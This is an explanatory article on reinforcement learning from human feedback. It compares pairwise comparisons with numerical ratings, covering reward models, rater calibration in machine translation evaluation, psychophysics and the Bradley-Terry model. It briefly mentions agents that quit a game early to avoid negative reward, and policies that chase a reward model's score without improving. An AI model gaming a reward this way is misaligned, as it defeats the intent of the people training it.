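# Pairwise comparisons versus numerical ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback

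## What are people asked to judge in reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it does. It suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, such as answering a question helpfully or making a simulated robot do a backflip. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose training relied on it. It is now one of several training stages that follow a language model's long initial training on web text, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

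The people who judge responses, called labellers, have two main ways to do it. They can rate a single response with a number on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, or compare two responses and pick the better one. Comparisons are the default for language models, but the term RLHF covers both. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the term at first meant learning from relative judgments, and they now also include numerical scores, corrections and remarks in ordinary language.

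The usual argument for comparisons is that people find them easier than numerical ratings, and that different labellers can mean different things by the same score. How much either point matters depends on how developers use the judgments.

### Policy, reward and reward model

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. Lambert's example is a thermostat that, at each moment, reads the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. Its rule for deciding, such as "on if below 70", is called its policy. Training starts with a more or less random policy and adjusts it to collect more reward over time.

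A programmer can write a thermostat's reward in one line, but nobody has such a line for a good answer to a question about insomnia. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, make the same point about a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A reward computed from the robot's sensors would only approximate the aim, and the agent would maximise that approximation. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early because that avoided negative rewards.

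A person could instead give the reward at each step, but this would take too much time. Christiano and colleagues point out that the systems they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A thousand hours is about half a working year of uninterrupted watching for one training run, and a developer may need many runs.

Labellers judge a small sample of the behaviour, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments and scores the rest. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Kaufmann and colleagues say that keeping the reward model separate also lets developers train it with standard supervised learning, test it on its own before using it, and continue training the agent when no labeller is available.

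For a chatbot the set-up is simpler than for a robot. The prompt is the situation, the whole response counts as one action, and the response earns one reward. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions at all. They then collect human judgments and fit the reward model to them. In the last step the language model, which is now the policy, writes responses to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The quantity that this last step maximises is

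average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy, starting policy)

where x is a prompt, y a response and r(x, y) the reward model's score. KL is a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they began, and β sets how much that movement costs. The penalty is there because r is only a stand-in for what the labellers want. A policy that chases the score without restraint can end up with responses that score well and are no better for it.

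The formula needs a number for every response, so a labeller's answer to any question must be expressed as a number before it can be used to train the policy.

### One prompt, two answers, two ways of asking

Lambert shows two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" The first is a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and keeping the bedroom quiet and dark. The second is a plan with headings, numbered steps for tonight, a list of daily habits, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the problem persists. Suppose a labeller thinks both answers are decent and the second is somewhat better.

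Under a rating scheme the labeller sees the question with the short answer and gives it a 5 out of 7. The long answer comes up separately, perhaps an hour later, perhaps on someone else's screen, and gets a 6. The database now holds two records:

- (question, short answer, 5)
- (question, long answer, 6)

Each record can be used without the other. The reward model scores each answer, and training reduces the squared difference between that score and the labeller's. If the reward model currently gives the short answer 4.2 and the long one 6.5, the squared errors are 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.5² = 0.25. Training pulls the first score up towards 5 and the second down towards 6. A loss that fits each response separately is called a pointwise loss.

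Under a comparison scheme the labeller sees both answers side by side and picks the long one. The database holds one record:

- (question, long answer preferred, short answer rejected)

A pairwise comparison contains no number and doesn't record whether the labeller thought both answers were decent. Real interfaces often let labellers do a little more than pick one answer. Christiano and colleagues also let people declare a tie, which was stored as an even split between the two options, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the pair was discarded.

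The reward model again scores each answer separately, 4.2 and 6.5, but training now looks only at the difference between the scores. The standard objective is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ is a curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choices between two items. With a difference of 2.3 the loss is about 0.10, and it would be the same if the two scores were 104.2 and 106.5. This is a pairwise loss. After training, the reward model takes one prompt and one response and returns one number, just as it would have done after training on ratings.

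The two schemes do not push the reward model the same way, though, even with the same labeller holding the same opinion. The ratings put the answers one point apart, so the pointwise loss narrows the gap from 2.3 towards 1. The pairwise loss, given this single record, widens it, because a bigger gap always makes the recorded choice look more probable. (With many records that conflict with one another, the widening stops somewhere.)

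### The question and the loss are separate choices

A developer can convert numerical ratings into pairwise comparisons. If a labeller rates one answer 5 and a longer answer 6, the developer can record that the longer answer was preferred. The pairwise loss then widens the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers exactly as it would if the labeller had compared them directly, so this effect doesn't depend on which question the labeller answered. Four rated answers to one prompt give up to six such pairs, or fewer if some ratings tie. Comparisons can't be converted back into the original ratings, because knowing that the longer answer was preferred isn't enough to recover the 5 and the 6.

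Developers already build preference pairs from data in which nobody chose between two responses. Lambert explains that in mathematics they can mark a correct answer as preferred and a wrong one as rejected without consulting a labeller. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) use demonstrations. They record each expert run as preferred to a run of random behaviour, then train on these pairs with the pairwise loss. Pointwise training can also use simpler labels than a seven-point scale. Some reward models for reasoning tasks learn from a "correct" or "incorrect" label on each solution.

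Whether comparisons work better than ratings depends both on which format gets more reliable judgments from labellers and on which loss trains a better reward model from a given set of judgments. An experiment that tests ratings with a pointwise loss against comparisons with a pairwise loss changes both the format and the loss, so either could explain a difference in the results.

Metz and colleagues used no human labellers in their own experiments. A program computed the true reward that an agent earned over short stretches of behaviour, then sorted the totals into ten equal-width bins to make ratings from 1 to 10. To make comparisons, it compared such totals two at a time, leaving out pairs that were nearly equal. They trained on the ratings with a squared-error loss and on the comparisons with a pairwise loss. These experiments can show how the two pipelines behave when the judgments are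 as accurate as the program's, but not whether people are better at rating or comparing.

Some methods do not use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which Lambert dates to 2023, trains the policy directly on the stored pairs. The distinction between comparisons and ratings still applies, since the pairs can come from either.

### Before 2017: scores and preferences

Early researchers mostly picked one format and built a system around it. Knox and Stone (2008) chose scores for *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval of what it has just done. They first tested it on the computer game Tetris. While each new piece fell, the trainer could press "p" if the agent had placed the previous piece well or "n" if it had placed it badly. Their instructions let trainers press a key repeatedly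 to make the signal stronger.

The agent learned to predict these signals. After each one, it corrected its prediction by a small fraction of the difference between the trainer's score and the prediction, which is a simple form of pointwise training. It made no correction when the trainer pressed nothing, since the trainer might have stopped paying attention. It then chose the move with the highest predicted score. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives a fuller account, in which nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. The best automated methods of the time started more slowly and had learned nothing useful in their first hundred games, but after thousands of games they cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game.

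The format was harder to use in a second task, Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to climb out. The agent acted roughly every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to grade individual actions, so the program spread the feedback from each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

TAMER's scores could also be partly a teaching tactic rather than a measurement of quality. The Tetris trainers received a tip that if the agent wasn't doing what they wanted, they should give more disapproval and less approval until it made the right move, then reward it heavily. Knox and Stone suspected, but did not test, that trainers also raise their standards as the agent improves. They also observed that an agent which always takes the move with the highest predicted score behaves as it would with the trainer's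 exact scores, as long as its predictions rank the available moves as the trainer would.

The other line of work asked for rankings from the start. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two groups working independently in 2011. Cheng and colleagues (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, learned from rankings of an agent's possible actions in a given situation. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, used rankings of whole robot runs. Their intended application was swarms of small robots, where an expert wants a certain collective behaviour and can judge which of two runs was better, but can neither write a reward for an individual robot nor demonstrate what it should do.

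Akrour and colleagues turned those rankings into numbers. Their program described each run by the share of time the robot spent in each kind of sensor-and-motor state, then searched for weights that gave the preferred run the higher total. The robot could then use these weights to score new candidate behaviours and show the expert only a promising one. In a simulated maze, it reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the expert saw every candidate. However, the expert was a few lines of code that preferred whichever run got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The result therefore supports learning a score from judgments, but doesn't show how well people rank robots. *APRIL* (2012), a follow-up by the same three researchers, compared each new run only with the best one so far and chose more carefully which run to show next. It needed only a couple of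 dozen rankings on two test problems.

Whole runs are long, and an expert may like one part and dislike another. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also from 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used short snippets instead, usually ten steps long. Their expert, again a program, saw two snippets that began from the same state and picked the one closer to the target behaviour. They stored the two snippets and the answer, much as in the sleep example, and inferred the desired policy from these records without a reward model.

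Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, give a reason why preferences appealed to people who train robots. When a robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's, it is hard to tell whether a movement at one instant is good, and much easier to judge how a stretch of behaviour turned out. This is a better reason to show people longer stretches than to ask for comparisons, since a person could also rate a whole stretch. TAMER's trainers scored single moves, while the preference experts ranked snippets or whole runs, so the two lines of work differed in both what people saw and what they were asked. Christiano and colleagues continued the preference work in 2017, using clips one or two seconds long, neural networks instead of hand-built features, and people to make the comparisons.

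## Why are numerical ratings hard to calibrate?

Pointwise training treats a 6 as the same measurement regardless of who gave it or when. Ratings are calibrated to the extent that this is true. Collecting more ratings doesn't necessarily fix poor calibration. Random errors tend to cancel out over many judgments, but a generous labeller raises every score they give, so the answers they happened to rate look better than they are.

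Suppose two labellers rate answers from 1 to 10, and each answer has a true quality on the same scale. Labeller A is lenient and adds 2 to the true quality, while labeller B is strict and subtracts 1. A rates an answer of quality 5 as a 7, and B rates an answer of quality 6 as a 5. The worse answer gets a rating two points higher, and a reward model that fits these ratings will learn to score it higher too. Yet either labeller would have ranked the two answers correctly after seeing both.

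Subtracting each labeller's average rating fully corrects for differences in leniency only if the labellers saw batches of the same average quality. If both batches had an average quality of 5, A's ratings average 7 and B's average 4. A's answer then scores 0 and B's scores +1, so the better answer ranks higher. But if A's batch had an average quality of 4 and B's an average of 6, A's ratings average 6 and B's average 5. A's answer then scores +1 and B's scores 0, so the worse answer ranks higher again. A developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether a labeller was lenient and saw poor answers or was fair and saw better ones.

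### How people use a 0 to 100 scale

A constant shift is the mildest kind of miscalibration. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) also describes a moderate reviewer paired with an extreme one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the moderate reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 mean the same as the extreme reviewer's 0.1 and 0.9. Subtracting each reviewer's average rating doesn't remove most of that difference.

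To measure such differences, researchers need many people to score the same items. The organisers of the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where human judges score the output of translation systems entered by research groups, arranged this in 2022. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) analyses the scores that 17 judges gave to the same 95 English-to-Japanese segments, in the same order, on a slider from 0 to 100.

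One judge never went below 52, while most of the others gave at least some scores under 25. Another put most scores at the two ends of the scale and few in the middle. A third used only 13 different numbers. Of this judge's 100 scores, 53 were between 98 and 100, and almost all the rest were close to 67 or 33, where the slider had tick marks. In earlier years, when the ticks were at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, the scores of judges like this clustered around those points. The most extreme judge placed all 100 scores between 83 and 87. Researchers have also measured differences in scale use among painting experts.

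If a judge bunches its ratings near the top, the ratings become less useful for training as the policy improves. More of the policy's responses are rated 98 or above, and the ratings stop separating good responses from very good ones.

The same person can also be inconsistent. When judges scored segments twice, most judges' two scores typically differed by 5 points or less, but some judges' scores typically differed by as much as 29. These figures are rough because each judge repeated only five to seven segments.

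There is less evidence about steady drift over a session. Knowles and Lo suggest that judges may change as they tire or become more familiar with the task, but did not measure this. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) point to another cause in *Contrastive ESA*. Common scoring tools don't let judges return to earlier screens after discovering a new kind of error. A judge who notices halfway through that a system keeps dropping the word "not" will mark it down from then on, while the earlier translations keep their high scores.

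### Absolute judgment in the laboratory

Psychologists studied a simpler version of this problem long before reward models existed, using absolute judgment tasks, in which a person assigns numbers to items one at a time. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews such experiments. In one, listeners heard a tone, tried to give its assigned number, and then learned the correct answer. They never confused the tones when there were only two or three and rarely did when there were four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more, even though the tones ranged from a low hum to a high whistle.

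Miller measured performance in bits. One bit is enough information to decide between two equally likely options, two bits among four, and three bits among eight. For pitch, listeners' performance levelled off at about 2.5 bits, or six tones, however many tones the experimenter added. The limit was about five levels for loudness and four for the saltiness of water. The average across all the simple qualities Miller collected was 2.6 bits, or roughly 6.5 categories. Psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales because they suspected that finer steps add little, and Miller thought the pitch results supported them.

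One of these experiments tested a scale like the 0 to 100 slider. Observers judged where a pointer lay between two marks. In one version they could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in another they could name only positions that the experimenter used. In both versions the answers carried about 3.25 bits of information, enough to distinguish nine or ten positions, so allowing more answers didn't make them more informative.

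These limits apply to items that vary in only one respect, unlike a chatbot's answers. When tones differed in six ways at once, such as pitch, loudness and duration, listeners could distinguish about 150 categories (7.2 bits), but they gave six separate ratings for each tone. A labeller who gives one overall rating has to combine the answer's accuracy, tone, length and everything else into a single number, and Miller's data don't show how many levels of quality a labeller can distinguish that way.

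The limit holds even when people can hear or see the differences. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, describe experiments in which people could tell two neighbouring items apart almost perfectly when those were the only two in the set, but often gave them the wrong numbers when the set was larger. Spacing the items further apart barely helped.

The order of items also affects how people judge them. Judgments are biased towards the previous item, so a quiet tone after a loud one gets a number that is slightly too high. Earlier items have a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong order effects. If ratings of text behave the same way, an answer's score depends partly on which answers were rated before it.

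They explain all this by proposing that people have no stable internal scale. A person instead judges how much the current item differs from the previous one and adds that difference to the previous correct answer. On this account, a rating is already a comparison, but the database doesn't record which item the person compared the current one with.

Other psychologists dispute the mechanism. Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, showed people lines of eight lengths and asked them to report the size of the jump from the previous line. People did badly, and their errors followed a different pattern from those in ordinary absolute judgment. The researchers conclude that people more likely compare each item with remembered examples. An earlier objection was that accuracy rises after large jumps between items, which the relative account seemed unable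 to explain. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the account predicts this rise but underestimates its size.

Poor performance on the jump task is weak evidence against side-by-side comparisons. Participants had to remember a line they could no longer see and say how much it differed from the current one, whereas a labeller comparing two answers can reread both and only has to pick one. The laboratory participants were also judging tones and lines, where each judgment had a correct answer that they usually learned after the trial. Labellers rating chatbot answers rarely have a correct answer to guide them.

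### Ratings that change as the policy improves

A rating can also change because the labeller is watching the policy learn. Knox and Stone suspected that people training a Tetris agent raised their standards as it got better. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Online participants had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, they set a slider between −50 and 50, whose labels ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

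The researchers had programmed every move in advance. In the first two runs, one group of participants saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, another saw an "alright" dog that took a safe detour, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest safe route. In the third run, every dog took the detour. The researchers then compared the groups' feedback on the first step of that run, which was the same action from the same square in all three groups.

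| Behaviour in the first two runs | Average feedback for the identical step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The step earned mild praise after a bad start and punishment after an alright or good one. The bad group differed from each of the other two by a statistically significant amount, but the alright and good groups did not differ reliably.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

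A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from s onward, and the advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, V is about 1 and the middle action has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent has learned to take the best one, V is about 3 and the middle action has an advantage of about −1. The action's worth has not changed, but a trainer whose feedback follows the advantage first rewards it and later punishes it. The trainer also gives less and less praise for a good action as it becomes routine.

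This is a sensible way to teach, but it causes problems for a reward model that treats feedback as a fixed property of an action. If a developer pools the early +1 with the later −1, squared-error training pulls the predicted score towards 0. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly with each piece of feedback, on the assumption that the feedback measures advantage. They report a robot task in which Knox and Stone's TAMER could unlearn good behaviour when the trainer's praise tapered off.

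A developer doesn't know in advance what a trainer's numbers mean. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can settle on sub-optimal behaviour with each of three kinds of feedback, including advantage and plain reward, and proves that a modified version converges for all three.

The problem is probably smaller for language models than the dog experiment suggests. Its participants were trying to change one dog's behaviour, and the researchers had told them how good it already was. A labeller who rates isolated answers against written instructions has less reason to use scores to teach. The risk is greater when the same labellers rate answers from one version of a model after another, because their idea of an average answer can rise with each version.

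### Standardising scores in machine translation

WMT's organisers have tried ratings, rankings and several fixes over two decades. In 2006 and 2007, their judges rated translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and for fluency. Knowles and Lo recount that the judges had few guidelines, so some invented rules of thumb and others used the scale to compare translations. Judges agreed less when rating than when ranking, and rating took a long time, so the organisers switched to rankings in 2008. Later, each judge ordered five translations of the same sentence, and a program split each ordering into pairs and computed an overall ranking of the translation systems.

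*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) describes two weaknesses of rankings. They ordered the translation systems without measuring how close the best one was to a perfect translation. They could also be unfair, because a system lost more often if it was frequently shown next to a human translation and won more often if it was shown next to a poor competitor.

In 2016 the WMT organisers tried direct assessment, in which a judge sees one translation and scores it from 0 to 100. The resulting order of systems correlated highly with the order from rankings. Direct assessment was also attractive because it took less time. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, a presentation at that year's conference, estimated that it required about two and a half hours of judging per system, compared with about eight for rankings. WMT made direct assessment its main method in 2017.

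This history gives only limited support to ratings as training data. The organisers validated the new scores by checking that they agreed with rankings, which couldn't show that ratings were more accurate. They also needed only an average score for each system, over hundreds of translations. A reward model has to learn from scores for individual responses, which one judge's habits affect far more.

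To deal with lenient and strict judges, WMT standardised the scores. The formula is

z = (score − judge's average) / judge's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the judge's scores spread, so the formula corrects for a narrow or wide range as well as for leniency. But it has the same flaw as subtracting the average in the example of A and B. In Knowles's illustration, a score of 50 becomes 0 in a batch of 25, 50, 50 and 75, 0.39 in a batch of 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 in a batch of 25, 50, 75 and 100. A translation therefore gets a higher adjusted score when the others in its batch are bad, whether or not the judge was strict.

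WMT's organisers knew that judges adjust their use of the scale to the general quality they see. At first they limited the effect by including every system in almost every batch, so that each faced the same mixture of competitors and judges. From 2019, many judges scored sentences within whole documents, and a batch of about 100 segments was often too small to include every system. Knowles tested the consequences by deleting one group of scores from past data, standardising the rest again, and checking whether the remaining systems kept their order, as they should if standardisation worked well.

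| Scores removed | Language pairs with a changed order, isolated sentences | Language pairs with a changed order, sentences in documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

Many of the changes were swaps between systems of similar quality. But in one English-to-German case, Knowles lowered only the scores of the human translations, and either of two machine systems could come out significantly ahead of the other, depending on the size of the reduction.

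Unequal assignment of judges can also distort unstandardised scores. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) warn in *Pearmut*, which presents software for running these evaluations, that a pessimistic judge may see one system more often than the others. Standardisation is even less reliable when each person gives only a few scores. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried standardising paper review scores and found it "significantly harmful".

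A better repair is to have everyone score a shared set of items. Suppose A and B rate the same ten answers, and A's ratings average 7 while B's average 4. The 3-point gap can't come from the answers, so a developer can remove it from the rest of their ratings. Knowles proposed such sets for WMT, and the 2022 data on Japanese come from one. The shared items add proportionally less work for people who rate more. For English to Chinese, the typical judge scored 3,600 other segments, so the 100 shared ones added less than 3%. For English to Japanese, the typical judge scored 800 others, so the shared ones added about 12%.

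A shared set of items lets a developer estimate each judge's leniency and spread. Standardising keeps the shape of each judge's scores, though, so it can't restore distinctions for a judge who gives more than half the items a 98 or higher. Knowles also warns that people may use the scale differently on the shared set if its quality differs from that of the other items they rate.

### Written anchors and several translations on one screen

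Another way to improve calibration is to tell people what the numbers mean. The 2022 slider had written descriptions at four of its seven tick marks, ranging from nonsense to perfect meaning and grammar. All the differences that Knowles and Lo found arose with these descriptions in place. There was no comparison group that rated without them, so we don't know how much they helped.

Zouhar and colleagues compared Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which a judge marks the minor and major errors in a translation and then scores it from 0 to 100, with a revised version. The revised scale moved in colour-coded steps of 5, and each band had a description. A score of 85 to 100, for example, meant complete meaning and at most minimal proofreading. Judges also received clearer guidelines and a tutorial. Professional translators using the revised version still differed by 13.4 points on average when scoring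 the same translation, down from 15.9 with the original. The average gap between one judge's repeated scores went from 5.9 to 5.5, a change within the margin of error. Because the guidelines, tutorial and scale all changed together, the results don't isolate the effect of the band descriptions.

The same researchers then varied how many translations of a document a judge saw at once, from one to four, and still asked for a separate score for each. Showing three translations instead of one reduced the average disagreement between judges from 20 points to 17, and the time per segment from 78 seconds to 54. Adding a fourth brought no further gain.

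Average scores were also 5 to 11 points higher for all ten sources (nine systems and a human translator) when two translations were on the screen instead of one. A score of 80 therefore meant different things in the two conditions, even though the scale and its descriptions were identical. The order of the sources hardly changed. When two translations appeared together, a stronger one slightly lowered the other's score, so the unfairness of rankings persisted in a weaker form.

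WMT has moved in this direction. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional judges used ESA for all but two language pairs in 2025. For the 2026 evaluation, WMT (2026) announced the side-by-side version of ESA, in which judges still give numbers but see competing translations together, as they did when WMT asked them to rank translations.

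### When miscalibrated scores still carry information

Wang and Shah proved that throwing away the numbers and keeping only each person's ordering wastes information, even if every labeller might use a different and unknown scale. In their basic case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer's scale can be distorted in any way that still gives a better item a higher score. Neither reviewer sees both items, so there is no ordering to use, and a method limited to orderings can only guess and is right half the time.

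Picking the item with the higher score is no better in the worst case. If one reviewer's scores always exceed the other's, this rule simply picks whatever the lenient reviewer received, and it too is right half the time. Wang and Shah show that no fixed rule beats guessing for every possible pair of scales. But a rule that involves some chance does. It picks the higher-scoring item with probability

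(1 + w(d)) / 2

where d is the gap between the two scores and w is a function that rises with the gap but stays below 1, such as d / (1 + d). The larger the gap, the more likely the rule is to trust it.

Labellers A and B show why this works. Suppose one answer has quality 5 and the other has quality 6. If A rates the worse answer and B rates the better one, the scores are 7 and 5, so the worse answer leads by 2. If they swap, A gives the better answer an 8 and B gives the worse one a 4, so the better answer leads by 4. With a gap of 2, the rule picks the higher score five times in six, so it is right one time in six. With a gap of 4, it picks the higher score nine times in ten, so it is right nine times in ten. Since both assignments are equally likely, the rule is right about 53% of the time.

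The better item's lead always outweighs its deficit in this way. Write f and g for the two reviewers' scales, and x and y for the qualities of the better and worse items. The better item's margin is f(x) − g(y) under one assignment and g(x) − f(y) under the other. Added together, these equal

[f(x) − f(y)] + [g(x) − g(y)]

and both brackets are positive, because each reviewer scores better items higher. So if the better item falls behind under one assignment, it must lead by more under the other.

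Wang and Shah extend the result to larger problems. When many reviewers each score one of two items, comparing the averages or medians may still do no better than guessing, because every extra reviewer adds another unknown scale. Applying their rule to pairs of scores and taking a majority vote always does better than guessing. When each reviewer scores two items from a longer list, Wang and Shah use the scores to settle cases that the orderings leave open. If every true ranking is equally likely, this recovers the full ranking more often than any method based on orderings alone.

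In a simulation with one biased reviewer, the best version of the rule made only about 9% fewer errors than guessing. When both reviewers were perfectly calibrated, it made about 25% fewer, but picking the higher score would have produced no errors.

The theorem supports keeping scores that people have already given more strongly than it supports asking for scores in the first place. In the two-item case, orderings are useless only because each reviewer sees a single item. If A or B had read both answers, that reviewer's ordering would have been right every time under the theorem's assumptions, compared with 53% of the time for the two separate scores.

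Wang and Shah also limit their claim to careful work such as peer review and laboratory tests. They note that in quick crowdsourced tasks, a person's scores may contradict how that person would rank the items, and that rankings are often easier and faster to give.

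## How does a choice between two responses become a numerical reward?

A lenient labeller and a strict one can agree about which of two answers is better even when their ratings of each answer differ by three points. But training a policy requires a numerical reward for every response, and a choice only shows which response the labeller preferred. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1920s when they wanted to measure things like the quality of handwriting. They knew that people who compare the same two items many times don't always pick the same one. How often they pick each item gives an estimate of how far apart the two are.

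### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone assumed that an item's apparent quality varies each time someone inspects it. It follows a normal distribution around a typical value, which is the item's score. A person comparing two items picks whichever looks better at that moment. The better item nearly always wins if the scores are far apart relative to this variation, but the worse item often wins if they are close.

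The law works backwards from the proportion of wins to the distance between the scores:

S₁ − S₂ = x · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the two scores, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the fluctuations, and r is the correlation between them. The proportion of wins determines x, which is 0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75% and 1.28 for 90%. In Thurstone's simplest version, both items fluctuate equally and independently, so the square root is 1.41σ. An item that wins 75% of the time then has a score 0.95σ higher than the other item's.

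The correlation r is one reason to expect comparisons to be less noisy than ratings. Thurstone pointed out that a judge in a generous mood sees more excellence in both specimens. This shared increase cancels when the judge compares them, whereas in separate ratings it would raise the scores. If both standard deviations are 1 and r is 0.5, the difference between the two impressions has a standard deviation of 1, instead of 1.41 when r is 0. Contrast has the opposite effect, because a very fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse. Thurstone expected this effect to be slight for complex items such as handwriting.

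### The Bradley-Terry model

In 1952 the statisticians Bradley and Terry published a model with a simpler formula. The mathematician Zermelo had already applied it to chess in the late 1920s, as Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, acknowledges. It gives each item a positive "worth" w, and

P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to derive this formula. One of them assumes only that odds should multiply. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. We can compare them indirectly by comparing A with B and then B with C. We count A as better than C if A beats B and B beats C, count C as better if both results go the other way, and ignore mixed results. The chance of the first outcome is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and of the second,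 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The odds are 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time.

To turn odds into scores, take C as the reference point and let each item's score be the natural logarithm of its odds of beating C:

- r(A) = ln 9 = 2.20
- r(B) = ln 3 = 1.10
- r(C) = ln 1 = 0

Because odds multiply, their logarithms add. The log odds of A beating B are therefore r(A) − r(B), which is again ln 3. Converting log odds back into a probability gives

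P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function rather than a standard deviation. This is the same model as before, with r = ln w.

Thurstone's simplest version predicts 91% for A against C, so it is hard to tell apart from the Bradley-Terry model in practice. Hamilton and colleagues trace the difference between the models to how fluctuating impressions are distributed. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, it follows a normal distribution and Thurstone's formula applies. If it is the strongest of those stimuli, it typically follows a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, which leads to the Bradley-Terry model.

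Real frequencies never fit together this neatly, so statisticians choose the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Bradley illustrates this with a taste test of four versions of a product:

| Versions compared | Comparisons | Wins for the first version | Wins under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 140 | 28 | 24.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 54 | 15 | 17.3 |
| 1 and 4 | 57 | 23 | 24.5 |
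| 2 and 3 | 63 | 46 | 43.7 |
| 2 and 4 | 58 | 47 | 45.5 |

The errors are no larger than chance would produce. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4 directly, but the fitted worths (0.229 and 0.143) imply that version 3 would win 62% of the time. Bradley reports that the model usually fits such consumer tests well. When it fails, one product often has a characteristic that the others lack.

### Training a reward model on choices

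Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each response in language model preference data usually appears in only one comparison, so nobody can calculate how often it wins. By contrast, a taste test has hundreds of comparisons of a few products, and Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models.

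A reward model avoids this problem by computing the score from the text, so that similar responses get similar scores. Suppose labellers prefer the answer with concrete steps in three out of four otherwise similar pairs. Training then pushes the model towards scoring answers with steps ln 3 higher than answers without them, even if no answer appears twice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

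The training objective is the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

−μ ln P − (1 − μ) ln(1 − P)

P is the predicted chance that the labeller prefers the first response. The label μ is 1 if they preferred the first, 0 if they preferred the second, and ½ for a tie. For a clear choice, the cross-entropy loss between μ and P reduces to −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), the standard pairwise loss.

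Suppose the reward model currently gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance of the labeller's choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. The slope of the loss is −0.31 for the preferred score and +0.31 for the rejected one, where 0.31 is 1 − 0.69. A gradient step moves each score against its slope. With a step size of 1, the scores become 1.51 and 0.09, the predicted chance rises to 0.81, and the loss falls to 0.22. (In practice, each step makes a small change to the network's weights, which also changes the scores of other answers.)

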